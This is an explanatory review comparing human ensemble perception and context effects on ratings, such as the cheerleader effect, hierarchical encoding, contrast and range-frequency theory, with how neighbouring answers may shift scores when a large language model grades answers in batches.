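# Human ensemble perception and context effects in batched LLM grading

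## Ensemble perception and batched grading: the two things compared

Ensemble perception is the human ability to see the average size, colour or expression of a group of similar things, often in a single glance. In batched grading, a user gives several answers together to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and asks for a score for each. Researchers in both fields have observed that the surrounding items can affect how one item is judged. People rate a face differently when other faces surround it, and an LLM can score an answer differently when other answers are in the same prompt.

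Psychologists have several explanations for the human effect. One is that memory blends each item with the average of its group. Another is that people judge an item as less like its neighbours than it is, and a third is that the other items change the standard people use. Each explanation has implications for how a model would grade a batch of answers, if models resemble people in this respect at all.

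### How people see a group

The classic experiments use circles. Ariely (2001), in *Seeing Sets*, showed two students a set of 4, 8, 12 or 16 spots for half a second, and then a single test spot. In one task, the students said whether the test spot was larger or smaller than the set's average. They did this well, with a threshold of about 4 to 6 percent when the spots were similar in size and 6 to 12 percent when the sizes varied widely. Larger sets did not make the task harder. In another task, the students said whether the test spot had been in the set. When its size fell within the set's range, they could not tell members from non-members, although their sizes differed by at least 18 percent.

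Averaging cancels random error, so someone with a blurred view of every spot would also judge the average better than the individual spots. Ariely checked this with a simulated viewer. An error of 12 percent per spot reproduced the results on averages, but the results on membership required an error of 40 percent, so blur can explain only part of the gap.

Two observers provide limited evidence, but Chong and Treisman (2003) studied the finding further. In their review *Ensemble Perception*, Whitney and Yamanashi Leib (2018) report that people perceive average size even in displays shown for less than a tenth of a second. They also note that average size remains somewhat controversial, in part because it is less clear that early vision has detectors for size.

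People average faces in much the same way. In a task described in *Stay calm in crowds*, Haberman and Whitney showed people 4 or 16 faces for two seconds, then asked whether a single test face was happier or sadder than the average of the crowd. People can judge this accurately. They are less sensitive to crowds of upside-down or scrambled faces, which suggests that the average comes from whole faces rather than patches of light and dark. Whitney and Yamanashi Leib also describe averages of more abstract qualities. In one experiment, people rated how lifelike a random group of animals, plants and household objects was, and their ratings closely tracked the mean of other people's ratings of the individual items. That result makes a comparison with grading more plausible, since the quality of an essay can't be physically measured either.

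### How the group changes the memory of one item

Knowing the average of a crowd changes how someone judges a single member only if the average affects their memory of that member. In what psychologists call hierarchical encoding, people remember an item partly through the average of its group, and the memory drifts toward that average.

Brady and Alvarez (2011), in *Hierarchical Encoding in Visual Working Memory*, tested the idea with coloured circles. Twenty-one people saw displays of three red, three blue and three green circles for 1.5 seconds each. They were told to remember the sizes of the red and blue circles and ignore the green ones. After a one-second blank, a black circle appeared where a red or blue one had been, and they adjusted it to the size they remembered.

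The displays came in matched pairs, with circles of the same sizes in the same places, except that the tested circle and another circle swapped colours. This put the tested circle in the colour group with larger circles in one display and the group with smaller circles in the other. People reported it as 1.11 times as large when it was in the group with larger circles. If they had reported the group's average, the ratio would have been 1.6, so the remembered size had moved about 18 percent of the way from the true size to the average of its colour.

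Brady and Alvarez treat this drift as a sensible way to use a poor memory. Suppose the red circles in a display are all quite large, but a viewer remembers one of them as fairly small. The viewer probably remembers that circle as smaller than it was, so a report closer to the group's average will have a smaller error, on average, than a report of the raw memory. The noisier the memory of the circle, the more weight the viewer should give to the group's average.

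The bias disappeared when a cue told people beforehand which circle they would have to report, so Brady and Alvarez attribute it to memory rather than perception. When they removed the green circles, so that colour no longer mattered to the task, people's reports were still biased toward the average of the whole display, but no longer toward the average of the colour group. Which circles influence a report therefore depends on how people group them.

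The effect is probably much smaller than the first experiment suggested. Papenmeier and Timm failed to reproduce it in three unpublished attempts with 21 people each. They then ran a registered replication on 663 people, with methods and analysis fixed in advance (*Do group ensemble statistics bias visual working memory for individual items?*, 2020). The bias appeared, but it was only 1.34 pixels, for circles mostly tens of pixels across. About 58 percent of people showed it in the expected direction, compared with 19 of 21 in the original experiment.

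Surrounding circles can also shift a circle's judged size away from their own. Choi and Golomb (2024), in *The perceptual and mnemonic effects of ensemble representation on individual size representation*, asked people to compare a white circle shown among black circles with a white circle shown alone. People tended to judge the target as larger when the black circles were smaller than it, and as smaller when the black circles were larger. The effect was about twice as strong when people answered right after seeing the group as when they had to hold the target in memory for two seconds first. The Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks bigger when smaller circles surround it, goes in the same direction.

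It is not settled why Brady and Alvarez found a pull and Choi and Golomb found a push. In Choi and Golomb's later study, the black circles were irrelevant to the task, and the target was usually at or near one end of the range of sizes. But a supplementary test with less extreme targets also produced a push. Choi and Golomb mention a framework on which people rely on the group when their memory of an item is uncertain, and exaggerate differences when they have stored similar items well. So even for circles, human judgments are not biased in a single direction that a model could match.

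In the cheerleader effect, people rate a face as more attractive in a group than alone, usually by 1.5 to 2 percent of the rating scale, according to *Limited evidence of hierarchical encoding in the cheerleader effect* (Carragher, Thomas and colleagues, 2019). One proposed explanation is hierarchical encoding, in which people remember a face as closer to the group's average than it was. Because average faces tend to look attractive, this would make them remember the face as more attractive.

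### How a language model grades

An LLM grader, also called an LLM judge, is a language model prompted to score, accept or reject answers, essays, documents or proposals. The prompt usually contains the work and a rubric that gives the criteria and explains the scale. The model may return a score, such as 7 out of 10, or a verdict of accept or reject. It may also make a pairwise choice by reading two answers and naming the better one. A pairwise choice depends on the other answer by design. The harder case is a score or verdict that should describe one item but changes depending on the other items graded with it.

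In single-item grading, the model scores each item in a separate context, while in batched grading it scores several items in one context. The target is the item whose score is under study, and its neighbours are the other items in the batch.

One reason to batch is to save money, since providers typically charge by the amount of text and a user who grades thirty essays separately pays for the same rubric thirty times. Li and Ding (2026) give this reason in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, and add that the other items in the batch set a standard for each item, much as they do for a panel reading a stack of grant proposals. In their main experiment, three commercial models each read 30 research proposals in one context and accepted or rejected them one after another. Each model did this 200 times, with the proposals in a new order each time.

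Some researchers favor batched grading mainly because the other items provide a standard. In *BatchEval*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024) observe that people grade against both the criterion and the other work in the pile, while a model that grades one item at a time has only the criterion. They imagine two texts that human raters would score 2.2 and 1.8. A model that sees each text alone may give both a 2, but a model that sees them together can compare them and give the better one a higher score.

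Their method puts ten texts in each prompt, regroups the texts over five rounds and averages each text's scores. They report closer agreement with human raters than the best earlier LLM methods achieved, at 64 percent of the cost on average. Some of that saving comes from generating fewer scores rather than from sharing a prompt, because the single-item methods in the comparison generated twenty scores per text.

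Yuan and colleagues want neighbouring items in a batch to influence the score. Li and Ding treat a related influence as a measurement problem. If the model's verdict on the fifth proposal depends on the verdict it has just given on the fourth, averaging over many runs may not recover its judgement of the fifth alone. Both views can be right, because a neighbour can help a grader see a real difference in quality and can also shift a score for reasons unrelated to quality.

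"Batched" has another meaning in this literature. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a batch is several rubric criteria that the model applies to an answer in one prompt. Accuracy fell in seven of eight settings when the criteria were batched. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, also became more lenient, while the larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Criteria are not neighbours in the sense used here, since they are not other pieces of work. But the result means that a longer and busier prompt can change a grader's leniency even when it contains no other answers.

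### What can share a context with the target

Studies of "context effects" differ in how other material reaches the grader. In the simplest method, the user pastes a list of all the items into one prompt, and the model then writes a score for each. In a running conversation, the user sends an item, receives a score, and sends the next item in the same chat, so by the tenth item the context holds the nine earlier items and the model's scores for them. A language model reads left to right, so whatever it writes can depend only on the text before it.

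When the items come in a list, the model has all of them in its context before it gives its first score, roughly like a person who looks at a group of faces and then rates one. When they come one at a time in a conversation, the model is closer to a judge at a singing contest, who has to score the first act without having heard the others.

A prompt may also include an earlier score, such as a note that a previous reviewer gave the same essay 4 out of 10. If the essay is graded alone and the model's score moves toward 4, the earlier score caused the shift, because there is no group to average. Lists and conversations often combine the influence of earlier items with that of the model's own earlier scores, because they contain both. Separating the two requires an experiment that changes the scores and keeps the items the same, or the reverse.

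Batched grading is different from batch processing on a server. Companies that run language models process many requests at the same time to make better use of their hardware, and some sell a cheaper overnight service called "batch". Those requests share no text, so someone who submits ten thousand essays that way, one per request, is doing single-item grading.

### Assimilation and contrast

Neighbouring items can shift a judgment in two directions. Assimilation moves it toward the level of the neighbours or of earlier verdicts, and contrast moves it away from that level. Suppose an essay gets 6 out of 10 when graded alone. In a batch of essays that deserve a 9, assimilation might raise its score to 6.5, while contrast might lower it to 5.5. Among weak neighbours, assimilation lowers the score and contrast raises it. Brady and Alvarez found assimilation in their experiments with circles,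 and Choi and Golomb found contrast.

A difference between an essay's score alone and its score in a batch is not enough to show assimilation or contrast. If a model becomes more lenient whenever the prompt is long, the essay will rise to 6.5 among both strong and weak neighbours. The same rise then looks like assimilation next to the strong essays and contrast next to the weak ones. The safer test, as in the matched pairs of circles, is to place the same target once among high neighbours and once among low ones and compare the two results. Many studies of LLM graders compare only scores given alone with scores given in a batch, so their results are weaker evidence of assimilation or contrast than they seem.

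The size of the shift and the conditions under which it occurs also matter. An effect of 2 percent of the scale and one of 20 percent are unlikely to have the same cause or the same consequences for a student. If hierarchical encoding is the right model, the pull should grow when the grader is less certain about the individual item, and it should come from the neighbours that the grader groups with the target. Which human account, if any, correctly predicts the direction, size and conditions of the LLM effects?

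## What each human account predicts for a batch of answers

Psychologists usually describe these accounts in words, which give the direction of an effect but seldom its size. Simple formulas make the accounts easier to compare. Let T be the quality of the target, M the average quality of the whole batch, including the target, and J the score the grader gives. S is an internal standard, the level of work the grader expects before reading the batch.

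Suppose a target answer has quality 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. A grader scores it alone, then in a set of three with two neighbours of quality 8, then with two of quality 5, and then with two of quality 2. The average qualities of the three sets are 7, 5 and 3.

### A pull toward the average or a push away from it

Under hierarchical encoding, the score mixes the target's own quality with the average of its set:

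J = (1 − w)T + wM

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0.2 is close to the pull in Brady and Alvarez's first experiment, though high given the replication. Among the 8s, the target gets 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4. Among the 5s it stays at 5, and among the 2s it drops to 4.6.

Contrast works in the other direction. As Messner, Carnelli and Höhener (2021), in *Change in Evaluation Mode Can Cause a Cheerleader Effect*, describe it, the neighbours become the standard of comparison, and the difference between the target and that standard pushes the rating away from them:

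J = T + k(T − M)

With a strength k of 0.2, the target gets 4.6 among the 8s, 5 among the 5s and 5.4 among the 2s. If the grader compared the target with the average of the neighbours only, the shifts under both rules would be 50% larger but in the same direction.

The two formulas differ only in sign, and neither changes the average score of the batch. For the set with true qualities of 8, 8 and 5, encoding gives 7.8, 7.8 and 5.4, while contrast gives 8.2, 8.2 and 4.6. Both sets of scores average 7, as the true qualities do. Encoding shrinks the gap between the best and worst answers from 3 points to 2.4, and contrast widens it to 3.6.

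A grader could do both at once. If w and k are both 0.2, the two effects cancel exactly, so a study that found no effect of neighbours could mean either that neither process was at work or that both were equally strong.

The accounts also make different predictions about which faces benefit from being seen in a group. Burns, Yang and Ying (2021) point out in *Friend Effects Framework* that under contrast, an attractive face should gain most from an unattractive group because it stands out. Under hierarchical encoding, the less attractive face should gain more, or lose less, in any group. In a batch of essays, hierarchical encoding would therefore favour the weakest essays, while contrast would favour the strongest.

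Both rules preserve the ranking within a batch but can distort comparisons between batches. Under encoding, an essay of quality 4.5 scores about 5.0 next to two 8s, while a better essay of quality 5 scores 4.6 next to two 2s. Someone who split a large class into batches and then ranked all the scores together would rank the weaker essay higher.

There is no reason to expect w to be the same for every answer. Brady and Alvarez treated the pull as a sensible correction for noise, and in its simplest form that idea gives a formula for the weight. If the grader's errors on single answers have variance e², and the true qualities in the batch have variance g², the weight that minimises error is

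w = e² / (e² + g²)

The weight is 0.2 when the typical error is half as large as the typical difference in quality, and 0.5 when they are equal. Brady and Alvarez used a fuller version with separate levels for the circle, its colour group and the whole display. They set the noise at 25 pixels, the spread of people's errors, and did not adjust it to fit the bias. Across displays, the model's predicted errors correlated at 0.89 with people's errors. For a batch of answers, the formula also predicts a stronger pull when the answers are close in quality.

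### Why the pull flatters faces

The encoding formula does not explain the cheerleader effect, in which faces get higher ratings on average when they are seen in groups. The formula leaves the group's average unchanged, so if some faces gain, others must lose as much.

Walker and Vul (2014) supply the missing step in *Hierarchical Encoding Makes Individuals in a Group Seem More Attractive*. In their account, the average face of a group is more attractive than the members' own faces, so a face that moves toward the average moves toward a face more attractive than the typical member's.

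There is good evidence that averaged faces are attractive. Langlois and Roggman digitised photographs of men and women, averaged them, and asked adults to judge the composites and the originals. In *Attractive Faces Are Only Average* (1990), they report that the adults judged the composites more attractive than almost all the faces that went into them.

This can happen because the best value for many facial features lies in the middle. *Preference and the Contextual Basis of Ideals in Judgment and Choice* (Wedell and Pettibone, 1999) separates domains in which more is better, such as money, from domains in which preference has a peak, such as the sweetness of a soft drink. Suppose attractiveness depends only on nose width and equals 10 minus the squared distance from an ideal width. If one face's nose is 2 units too narrow and another's is 2 units too wide, each face scores 6. Pulling both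 widths 20 percent of the way toward their average, which is the ideal, leaves each nose 1.6 units from it and raises both scores to 7.4.

Burns and colleagues illustrate the hierarchical account with a target of attractiveness 1 among three friends whose average is 5. The four average 4, so the target could gain as much as 3 points. But if everyone moved all the way to 4, the friends would lose an average of one point each, and the group's total would stay the same. To predict an overall gain, the account also needs the finding, which Burns and colleagues cite, that an averaged face is more attractive than the faces that make it up are on average.

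A bonus term b can represent that advantage:

J = (1 − w)T + w(M + b)

The average rating in the group now rises by w × b. On a 10-point scale, the usual cheerleader effect would be 0.15 to 0.2 points. If w is 0.2, an effect of that size requires the averaged face to be about 0.75 to 1 point more attractive than the mean of its members, which seems possible. If w is only 0.05, the averaged face would have to be 3 to 4 points more attractive, which is harder to believe.

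Messner and colleagues treat the bonus and the pull as two accounts. Their averaging account predicts that any face is rated higher in a group than alone. Their hierarchical encoding account predicts that a face's rating rises among more attractive faces, falls among less attractive ones, and stays the same among equally attractive ones. Evidence against hierarchical encoding in their sense may therefore not refute Walker and Vul's fuller version.

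Quality scores have no bonus for being near the average, because higher quality is better by definition. The average of an 8 and a 2 is 5, and pulling each score 20 percent of the way toward it gives 7.4 and 2.6, which still add up to 10. So an LLM grader that encoded answers exactly as people are supposed to encode faces would compress the scores in a batch without raising their average, and would show no cheerleader effect.

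### Could a blend of answers be better than its parts?

The conclusion fails when blending answers improves them, which sometimes happens. When one student overestimates a distance by 20 kilometres and another underestimates it by 20, the average of their answers is exactly right. Three history essays might each explain two different causes of a war, and an essay that combined them would cover all six. For some grading criteria, a middle value is also best, as it is for nose width. For example, an answer can be too long or too short, or too casual or too stiff.

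Many other blends are worse than either part. Half of one proof joined to half of another usually proves nothing, and mixing an essay supporting a tax with one opposing it does not improve the first essay. Options A and C on a multiple-choice test have no average.

Even where the blend is better, a grader's score would reflect that only if the grader mixed up what the answers contain, for example by crediting one history essay with a cause that only its neighbour discussed. A tired teacher might do this, and a language model with all the essays in one context conceivably could too. The same confusion would make the grader blame an essay for its neighbour's wrong dates, so the average score could rise or fall. If the grader instead mixed its overall impressions of quality, or just the numerical scores, the blend's advantage would not raise the average.

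An experiment could check this by placing an incomplete target essay beside two others of equal quality, which make the same points as the target in one condition and different points in the other. A pull toward the average quality would not change the target's score in either condition, because the target is already average for its batch. If the score rises only beside essays that make different points, the grader is blending content. Without such a result, a higher average score in batches is a reason to look for a cause other than encoding.

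### A change of standard

One such cause is a change of evaluation mode. Messner and colleagues give the example of a buyer who sees only one watch and has to judge it against a general idea of a good watch, while a buyer who sees several can compare them with one another. In symbols, the grader uses J = T + k(T − S) for an item alone and J = T + k(T − M) for the same item in a batch, so moving an item into a batch changes its score by k(S − M).

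Suppose that the internal standard is 6 and k is again 0.2. The target scores 4.8 alone, because it falls short of the standard. In batches it scores 4.6 among the 8s, 5.0 among the 5s and 5.4 among the 2s. Contrast predicts the same batched scores but a different score alone. The target therefore gains 0.2 points when graded with equally good neighbours, whereas contrast predicts no gain. With a standard of 4, it would score 5.2 alone and lose 0.2 points among the 5s.

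Hsee and Leclerc found this pattern in six studies of consumer products (*Will Products Look More Attractive When Presented Separately or Together?*, 1998). Products that compared well with their natural reference became less appealing when people saw them side by side, and products that compared poorly became more appealing. If grading works the same way, answers in a weak batch should score higher than they would alone, and answers in a strong batch should score lower. The simple formula shifts every score in a batch by the same amount, so the spread doesn't change.

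An LLM grader's standard may come partly from the rubric. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) analyse how this kind of information affects judgments of options seen alone. They imagine two business school applicants with admission test scores of 610 and 590. Someone who sees both will prefer the applicant with 610. People who see only one applicant, and know nothing about the test, will give either one about the same neutral rating. If they know that the average is 600, the applicant with 610 looks good and the one with 590 looks bad, but if the average is 500, both look good. If they know the range, the applicants will seem further apart when scores run from 550 to 650 than when they run from 400 to 800.

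A rubric that describes a 3, a 5 and an 8 in detail gives the grader much of the reference information it would otherwise take from neighbouring answers. If this account is right, batching should change scores most when the prompt specifies only a scale from 0 to 10, and least when it includes a full rubric and examples. Batching should also matter more for unfamiliar kinds of work. Hsee and colleagues cite an experiment in which information about the range affected judgments only of unfamiliar things.

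Some qualities are hard to judge in isolation, and their analysis predicts that these count for more in a comparison. The formula doesn't predict this. In one study, people set a salary for a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in a special language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Most people know what a grade average of 4.9 means, but few know whether 70 programs is a lot. People who saw both candidates offered the more experienced one $33,200 and the other $31,200. Separate groups who each saw one candidate offered the experienced one only $26,800 and the one with better grades $32,700.

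Joint evaluation can reverse a ranking, which encoding and contrast cannot do within a batch. For example, originality might count for more and spelling for less when essays are graded in a batch, because a grader can assess spelling without seeing other work. Separate scores for each criterion would reveal such a shift, but a single overall score could hide it.

The social account, suggested by Burns and colleagues, is simpler: viewers may assume that a person seen in a group is popular, and rate them as more attractive for that reason. The formula is J = T + c, where c is a constant gain from being in a group. If c is 0.2, near the usual size of the cheerleader effect, the target scores 5.2 in every batch. An essay doesn't seem popular because nine others share its prompt, so this reasoning doesn't carry over to grading. An LLM's scores could still rise uniformly for other reasons, for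 instance if long prompts made the model more lenient, so a uniform rise would fit the formula without supporting the social account.

### Place in the range and rank in the set

The rules so far use only the average of a set. Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, uses two other facts about it. One is where the item falls between the lowest and highest values, and the other is how many items it beats. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes the judgment as a weighted average of the two:

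J = vR + (1 − v)F

R is the item's place in the range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, so an item halfway up gets 0.5. F is its rank on the same scale, calculated as (rank − 1)/(n − 1) for n items ranked from lowest to highest. The weight v (w in Parducci's notation) is often close to 0.5, according to Wedell and Pettibone.

The range is set by the extremes that come to mind during judgment. For a grader with a rubric, these could plausibly be 0 and 10, which would fix R at 0.5 for the target whatever its neighbours are. The target's rank value is 0 among the 8s, 0.5 when it ties with the 5s, and 1 among the 2s. On the 10-point scale, its scores are 2.5, 5 and 7.5 respectively.

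These shifts are about six times as large as those from the contrast formula. In practice they would probably be smaller, because ranks are crude in a set of three and a grader familiar with many other essays might rank the target among those too. If the batch alone set the range, the target would get 0 among the 8s and 10 among the 2s, which is hard to imagine from a competent grader with a rubric.

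Rank can matter even when the average and range stay the same. For example, a batch with qualities 2, 3, 5, 6, 6 and 8 and a batch with qualities 2, 4, 4, 5, 7 and 8 both average 5 and run from 2 to 8. The encoding and contrast accounts predict that the quality-5 answer will score 5 in both batches. Range-frequency theory predicts a score of 4.5 in the first batch, where that answer ranks above two others, and 5.5 in the second, where it ranks above three.

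The theory also predicts the average score of a whole batch. Ranks always average 0.5, so only the range part can move the average:

average J = 0.5 + v(average R − 0.5)

In the batch of 8, 8 and 5, the average score is 6 instead of 7, and in the batch of 2, 2 and 5 it is 4 instead of 3. As in grading on a curve, strong batches lose points and weak batches gain them. A change of evaluation mode has much the same effect when the standard is near the middle of the scale.

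Parducci tested the prediction about averages with small sums of money. One group turned over cards to win between 1 and 21 cents, with the larger amounts more common. Another group won between 7 and 27 cents, with the smaller amounts more common. Both groups won 14 cents per turn on average. On a 7-point scale of satisfaction, the first group gave an average rating of 4.5 and the second 3.4. The formula predicted 4.5 and 3.5. Parducci also calculates that replacing half of the first group's 21-cent wins with 30-cent wins would lower its average rating to 4.0, because every other win would then be lower in the range. If a batch of essays sets its own range, adding one brilliant essay could lower the batch's average score in the same way.

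*Contextual Effects in Social Judgment* (Mellers and Birnbaum, 1983) reports the human experiment closest to grading. In it, 160 undergraduates rated hypothetical students' performance from their marks on one or two exams. Forty of the hypothetical students in the two-exam task appeared in two classes, one where most of the others had done badly and one where most had done well. The same marks earned higher ratings in the weak class, which is contrast in the sense used here.

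The shape of the effect favours range-frequency theory over the simple contrast formula. Ratings in one class were a curved function of ratings in the other, and range-frequency theory fitted the curve closely. The contrast formula, in which people judge each student by the distance from the class average, predicts a straight line. Mellers and Birnbaum also estimated the impressions behind the ratings and found them nearly identical in the two classes, so the classmates had changed how people turned an impression into a number.

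This is strong evidence about how people use a rating scale, but the "students" were only numbers on a page. Their marks left little uncertainty about how well each had done, and uncertainty should strengthen hierarchical encoding. Graders are much less sure how good an essay is. There is a hint of the same scale use in models, as *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) links more linear ratings under joint presentation to range-frequency theory.

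### The predictions side by side

The five rules give a target of quality 5 these scores. Encoding, contrast and the change of evaluation mode each have a strength of 0.2, the internal standard is 6, and the social gain is 0.2. Range-frequency theory weights range and rank equally. Its range is 0 to 10, and a target graded alone gets a middle rank.

| Account | Alone | With two 8s | With two 5s | With two 2s |
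|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical encoding | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Contrast | 5.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Change of evaluation mode | 4.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Social account | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Range-frequency | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Encoding and contrast are easy to separate by changing the neighbours. Contrast and a change of evaluation mode predict identical scores in every batch, so they can be distinguished only by the score the target gets when graded alone. An experiment therefore needs to grade the same target alone and among strong, equal and weak neighbours. It also needs targets above and below the grader's standard, because a target exactly at the standard would show no difference.

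Across a whole batch, the predictions compared with single-item grading are as follows.

| Account | Average score of the batch | Spread of scores | Effect of better neighbours | Targets that gain most | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical encoding | Unchanged for answers; higher for faces | Narrower | Raise the score | The weakest in the batch | None in a list; in a conversation, the pull starts with the second item |
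| Contrast | Unchanged | Wider | Lower the score | The strongest in the batch | None in a list; in a conversation, the push starts with the second item |
| Change of evaluation mode | Higher for weak batches, lower for strong ones | Unchanged, or wider on qualities that are hard to judge alone | Lower the score | All equally within a batch; weak batches gain most | None in a list; in a conversation, the standard shifts from S to the earlier items |
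| Social account | Higher | Unchanged | None | All equally | None in a list; in a conversation, the first item has no company |
| Range-frequency | Closer to the middle of the scale | Wider when answers are close in quality | Lower the score if they outrank the target | Those with a higher rank than their quality alone suggests | None in a list; in a conversation, range and rank change as items arrive |

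The encoding account and range-frequency theory are especially easy to tell apart when the answers in a batch are nearly equal. Suppose the true qualities are 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1. The encoding account predicts that a grader who is unsure about each answer will give all three almost the same score. Range-frequency theory predicts scores of 3.45, 6.0 and 8.55, because it scores answers partly by rank, which ignores the size of the gaps between them.

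The entries on order depend on whether the answers come in a list or a conversation. If the target comes first in a conversation, before two 8s, it scores 5 under both encoding and contrast. If it comes last, it scores 5.4 under encoding and 4.6 under contrast. For a change of evaluation mode, Hsee and colleagues describe joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum, with cases where one person judges several options in turn somewhere between them. None of the five rules gives extra weight to the item just before the target or to a particular position in the list, so those effects would need a separate explanation.

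Most of these shifts are also smaller than one step on a whole-number scale. A grader whose underlying judgment moves from 5 to 5.4 may still write 5 every time. If its scores vary from run to run, the shift might appear as a few more 6s, so a fair test needs many targets or many repeated runs.

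## Experiments on faces rated alone and in groups

Researchers test the cheerleader effect by collecting two ratings of the same face, one with the face alone and one with it in a group. Walker and Vul (2014) did this in five experiments, starting with ordinary group photographs. According to *Contrast Effect of Facial Attractiveness in Groups* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2020), Walker and Vul took 100 photographs of three people each and cut out a portrait of each person. The pose, expression and lighting were the same in both versions, but people rated the faces as more attractive in the group.

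In later experiments, Walker and Vul changed the viewing time, blurred the pictures and showed faces in sets of 4, 9 or 16. Faces were rated more attractive in groups each time, but two results did not fit their proposed explanation. An average of 16 faces is more regular than an average of 4, so it should be more attractive and raise ratings more. Scientific American's *The Cheerleader Effect* reports that Walker and Vul expected this and were surprised to find no difference between the three set sizes. Blurring should also have strengthened the effect, by making people less sure of each face, but it did not.

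The experiments may have been too small to detect an influence of group size. Burns and colleagues point to a later study of 522 people by Peng and colleagues, in which larger groups produced a larger effect.

Published figures for the size of Walker and Vul's effect are hard to compare. Hachette Learning's *the cheerleader effect*, a magazine article for students, reports a gain of 5.5 percent. Burns and colleagues give a partial eta squared of 0.197, which is the share of variation in ratings explained by whether a face is seen alone or in a group, after other sources of variation are set aside. If that figure comes from a simple comparison of the two conditions, it corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.5. Cohen's d is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains, so it measures how consistent the effect is across people, not how many points a face gains. Other teams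 using nearly the same procedure found gains of about 1.5 to 2.5 points out of 100, which is better evidence of the effect's size in points.

Carragher, Lawrence and colleagues (2018), in *Visuospatial asymmetries do not modulate the cheerleader effect*, published the first successful replication. Later studies often copied their procedure. Three faces appear side by side for two seconds, and a red frame then marks one of them for another second. All the faces disappear, and the viewer rates the marked face by clicking on a line from "very unattractive" to "very attractive". In the first experiment, 50 people rated faces higher in a group than alone, whether the other two faces were to the left of the target, to the right, or on both sides.

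The gain in this procedure could come from a shorter look at the target, because people tend to find faces less attractive the longer they look. A face shown alone stays on the screen for 2 seconds, but a viewer who looks equally at all three faces in a group before the frame appears will spend about 1.7 seconds on the target. *The cheerleader effect is robust to experimental manipulations of presentation time* (Carragher, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) varied the first period from 0.3 to 7 seconds. Faces were rated more attractive in groups at every duration, and the size of the gain did not depend on the duration.

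### Identical copies, houses and blended faces

If people remember a face as closer to the average of its group, showing it with copies of itself should not raise its rating, because the average of identical photographs is the same photograph. Carragher and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 28 people and 105 target faces. Each target appeared alone, with two other women, and with two copies of itself. Ratings were about 1.8 points out of 100 higher with the other women than alone (d = 0.89), and about 0.8 points higher with the copies than alone (d = 0.60). The smaller gain was statistically significant, and so was the difference between the two gains.

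A second group of 31 people saw some targets beside two different photographs of the same woman. These faces gained as much as faces beside strangers, so showing only one person was not why the copies reduced the effect. The effect seems to depend on the pictures being different, which averaging requires.

The smaller gain beside the copies is harder to explain by averaging. Carragher and colleagues mention that averaging might still account for it, since a viewer's impression of each copy contains some random error and an average of three impressions might look more regular than the photograph does. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Ying, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble Statistics Shape Face Adaptation and the Cheerleader Effect*, found no significant gain among identical faces. Burns and colleagues later reanalysed those data with a different measure and found a gain, but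 only with a one-tailed test (p = 0.038). Across the two teams' experiments, they estimate that identical faces produce about 30 percent of the usual effect.

Random error cannot explain the results Carragher and colleagues got when they replaced the neighbouring faces with houses. Their 29 participants rated faces 1.48 points higher beside other faces, and 0.75 points higher beside two houses, than alone. If people can average a face with two houses at all, the result is not an attractive face. Houses also gained 1.17 points beside other houses.

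Carragher and colleagues suggest that two processes may raise ratings. One adds roughly 0.8 points to any picture shown with others, and hierarchical encoding may add a similar amount when the other pictures are different faces. They consider the social account for the first process. It might extend to a face beside expensive houses, but it does not clearly explain why a house is rated higher near other houses. The mere presence of other pictures might be enough to raise the rating.

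They also tested the averaging account more directly by using software to blend each of ten groups of three faces into a single face, which stood in for the average that viewers are supposed to form. The 31 participants rated the blends at 52.5 on average and the original faces at 36.0. Each blend scored higher than all three faces that went into it. This supports the assumption that the average face of a group is more attractive than its members.

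The gap is also large enough to produce the cheerleader effect. The faces in this experiment gained 1.64 points when shown in a group, and their ratings would need to move only about 10 percent of the way toward the blend's rating to produce that gain. But if this were the cause, the faces furthest below their blend should gain the most, and the correlation between gap and gain was only 0.11, which was not significant.

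The null result is not decisive. With a pull of 10 percent, a face 10 points further below its blend would gain only one extra point, which an experiment with 30 faces could easily miss. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.26 to 0.45. Burns and colleagues add that contrast with the neighbours could have hidden the pull.

### Attractive and unattractive company

Carragher and colleagues chose the other faces in each group at random, so their experiments test whether being in a group changes a face's rating, but not how the group's attractiveness affects it. Ying and colleagues varied the group's attractiveness and found that the target seemed more attractive in less attractive groups, as contrast predicts. Even in attractive groups, faces were rated higher than when alone, though the gain was smaller. Ying and colleagues therefore combined the social account,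 which they call the "social positive effect", with a contrast effect that makes the gain larger or smaller.

Burns and colleagues then tested whether showing a face with very attractive ones could lower its rating instead of raising it. Thirty-four Chinese students first rated 45 women's faces from 1 to 7. The researchers chose four attractive faces (average rating 5.5) and four unattractive ones (average 2.3). The students later rated 14 other faces alone, with the four attractive faces, with the four unattractive ones, and with two of each.

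Ratings of a face rose by 0.29 points when it appeared among unattractive faces and fell by 0.19 points when it appeared among attractive ones. The pattern was the same in an experiment where the students only had to call each face attractive or unattractive. In mixed company, ratings changed by 0.05 points, which was not significant. This does not rule out the social positive effect, because the estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with a gain of 0.09 to 0.12 points, the usual size of the cheerleader effect on a 7-point scale.

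The same data contain the best evidence for hierarchical encoding among these studies. In all three kinds of group, the faces that a student had rated lowest alone tended to gain the most, or lose the least, when rated in the group. The correlations between a face's rating alone and its change in the group were −0.31, −0.28 and −0.19. Hierarchical encoding predicts this pattern, while simple contrast predicts the opposite.

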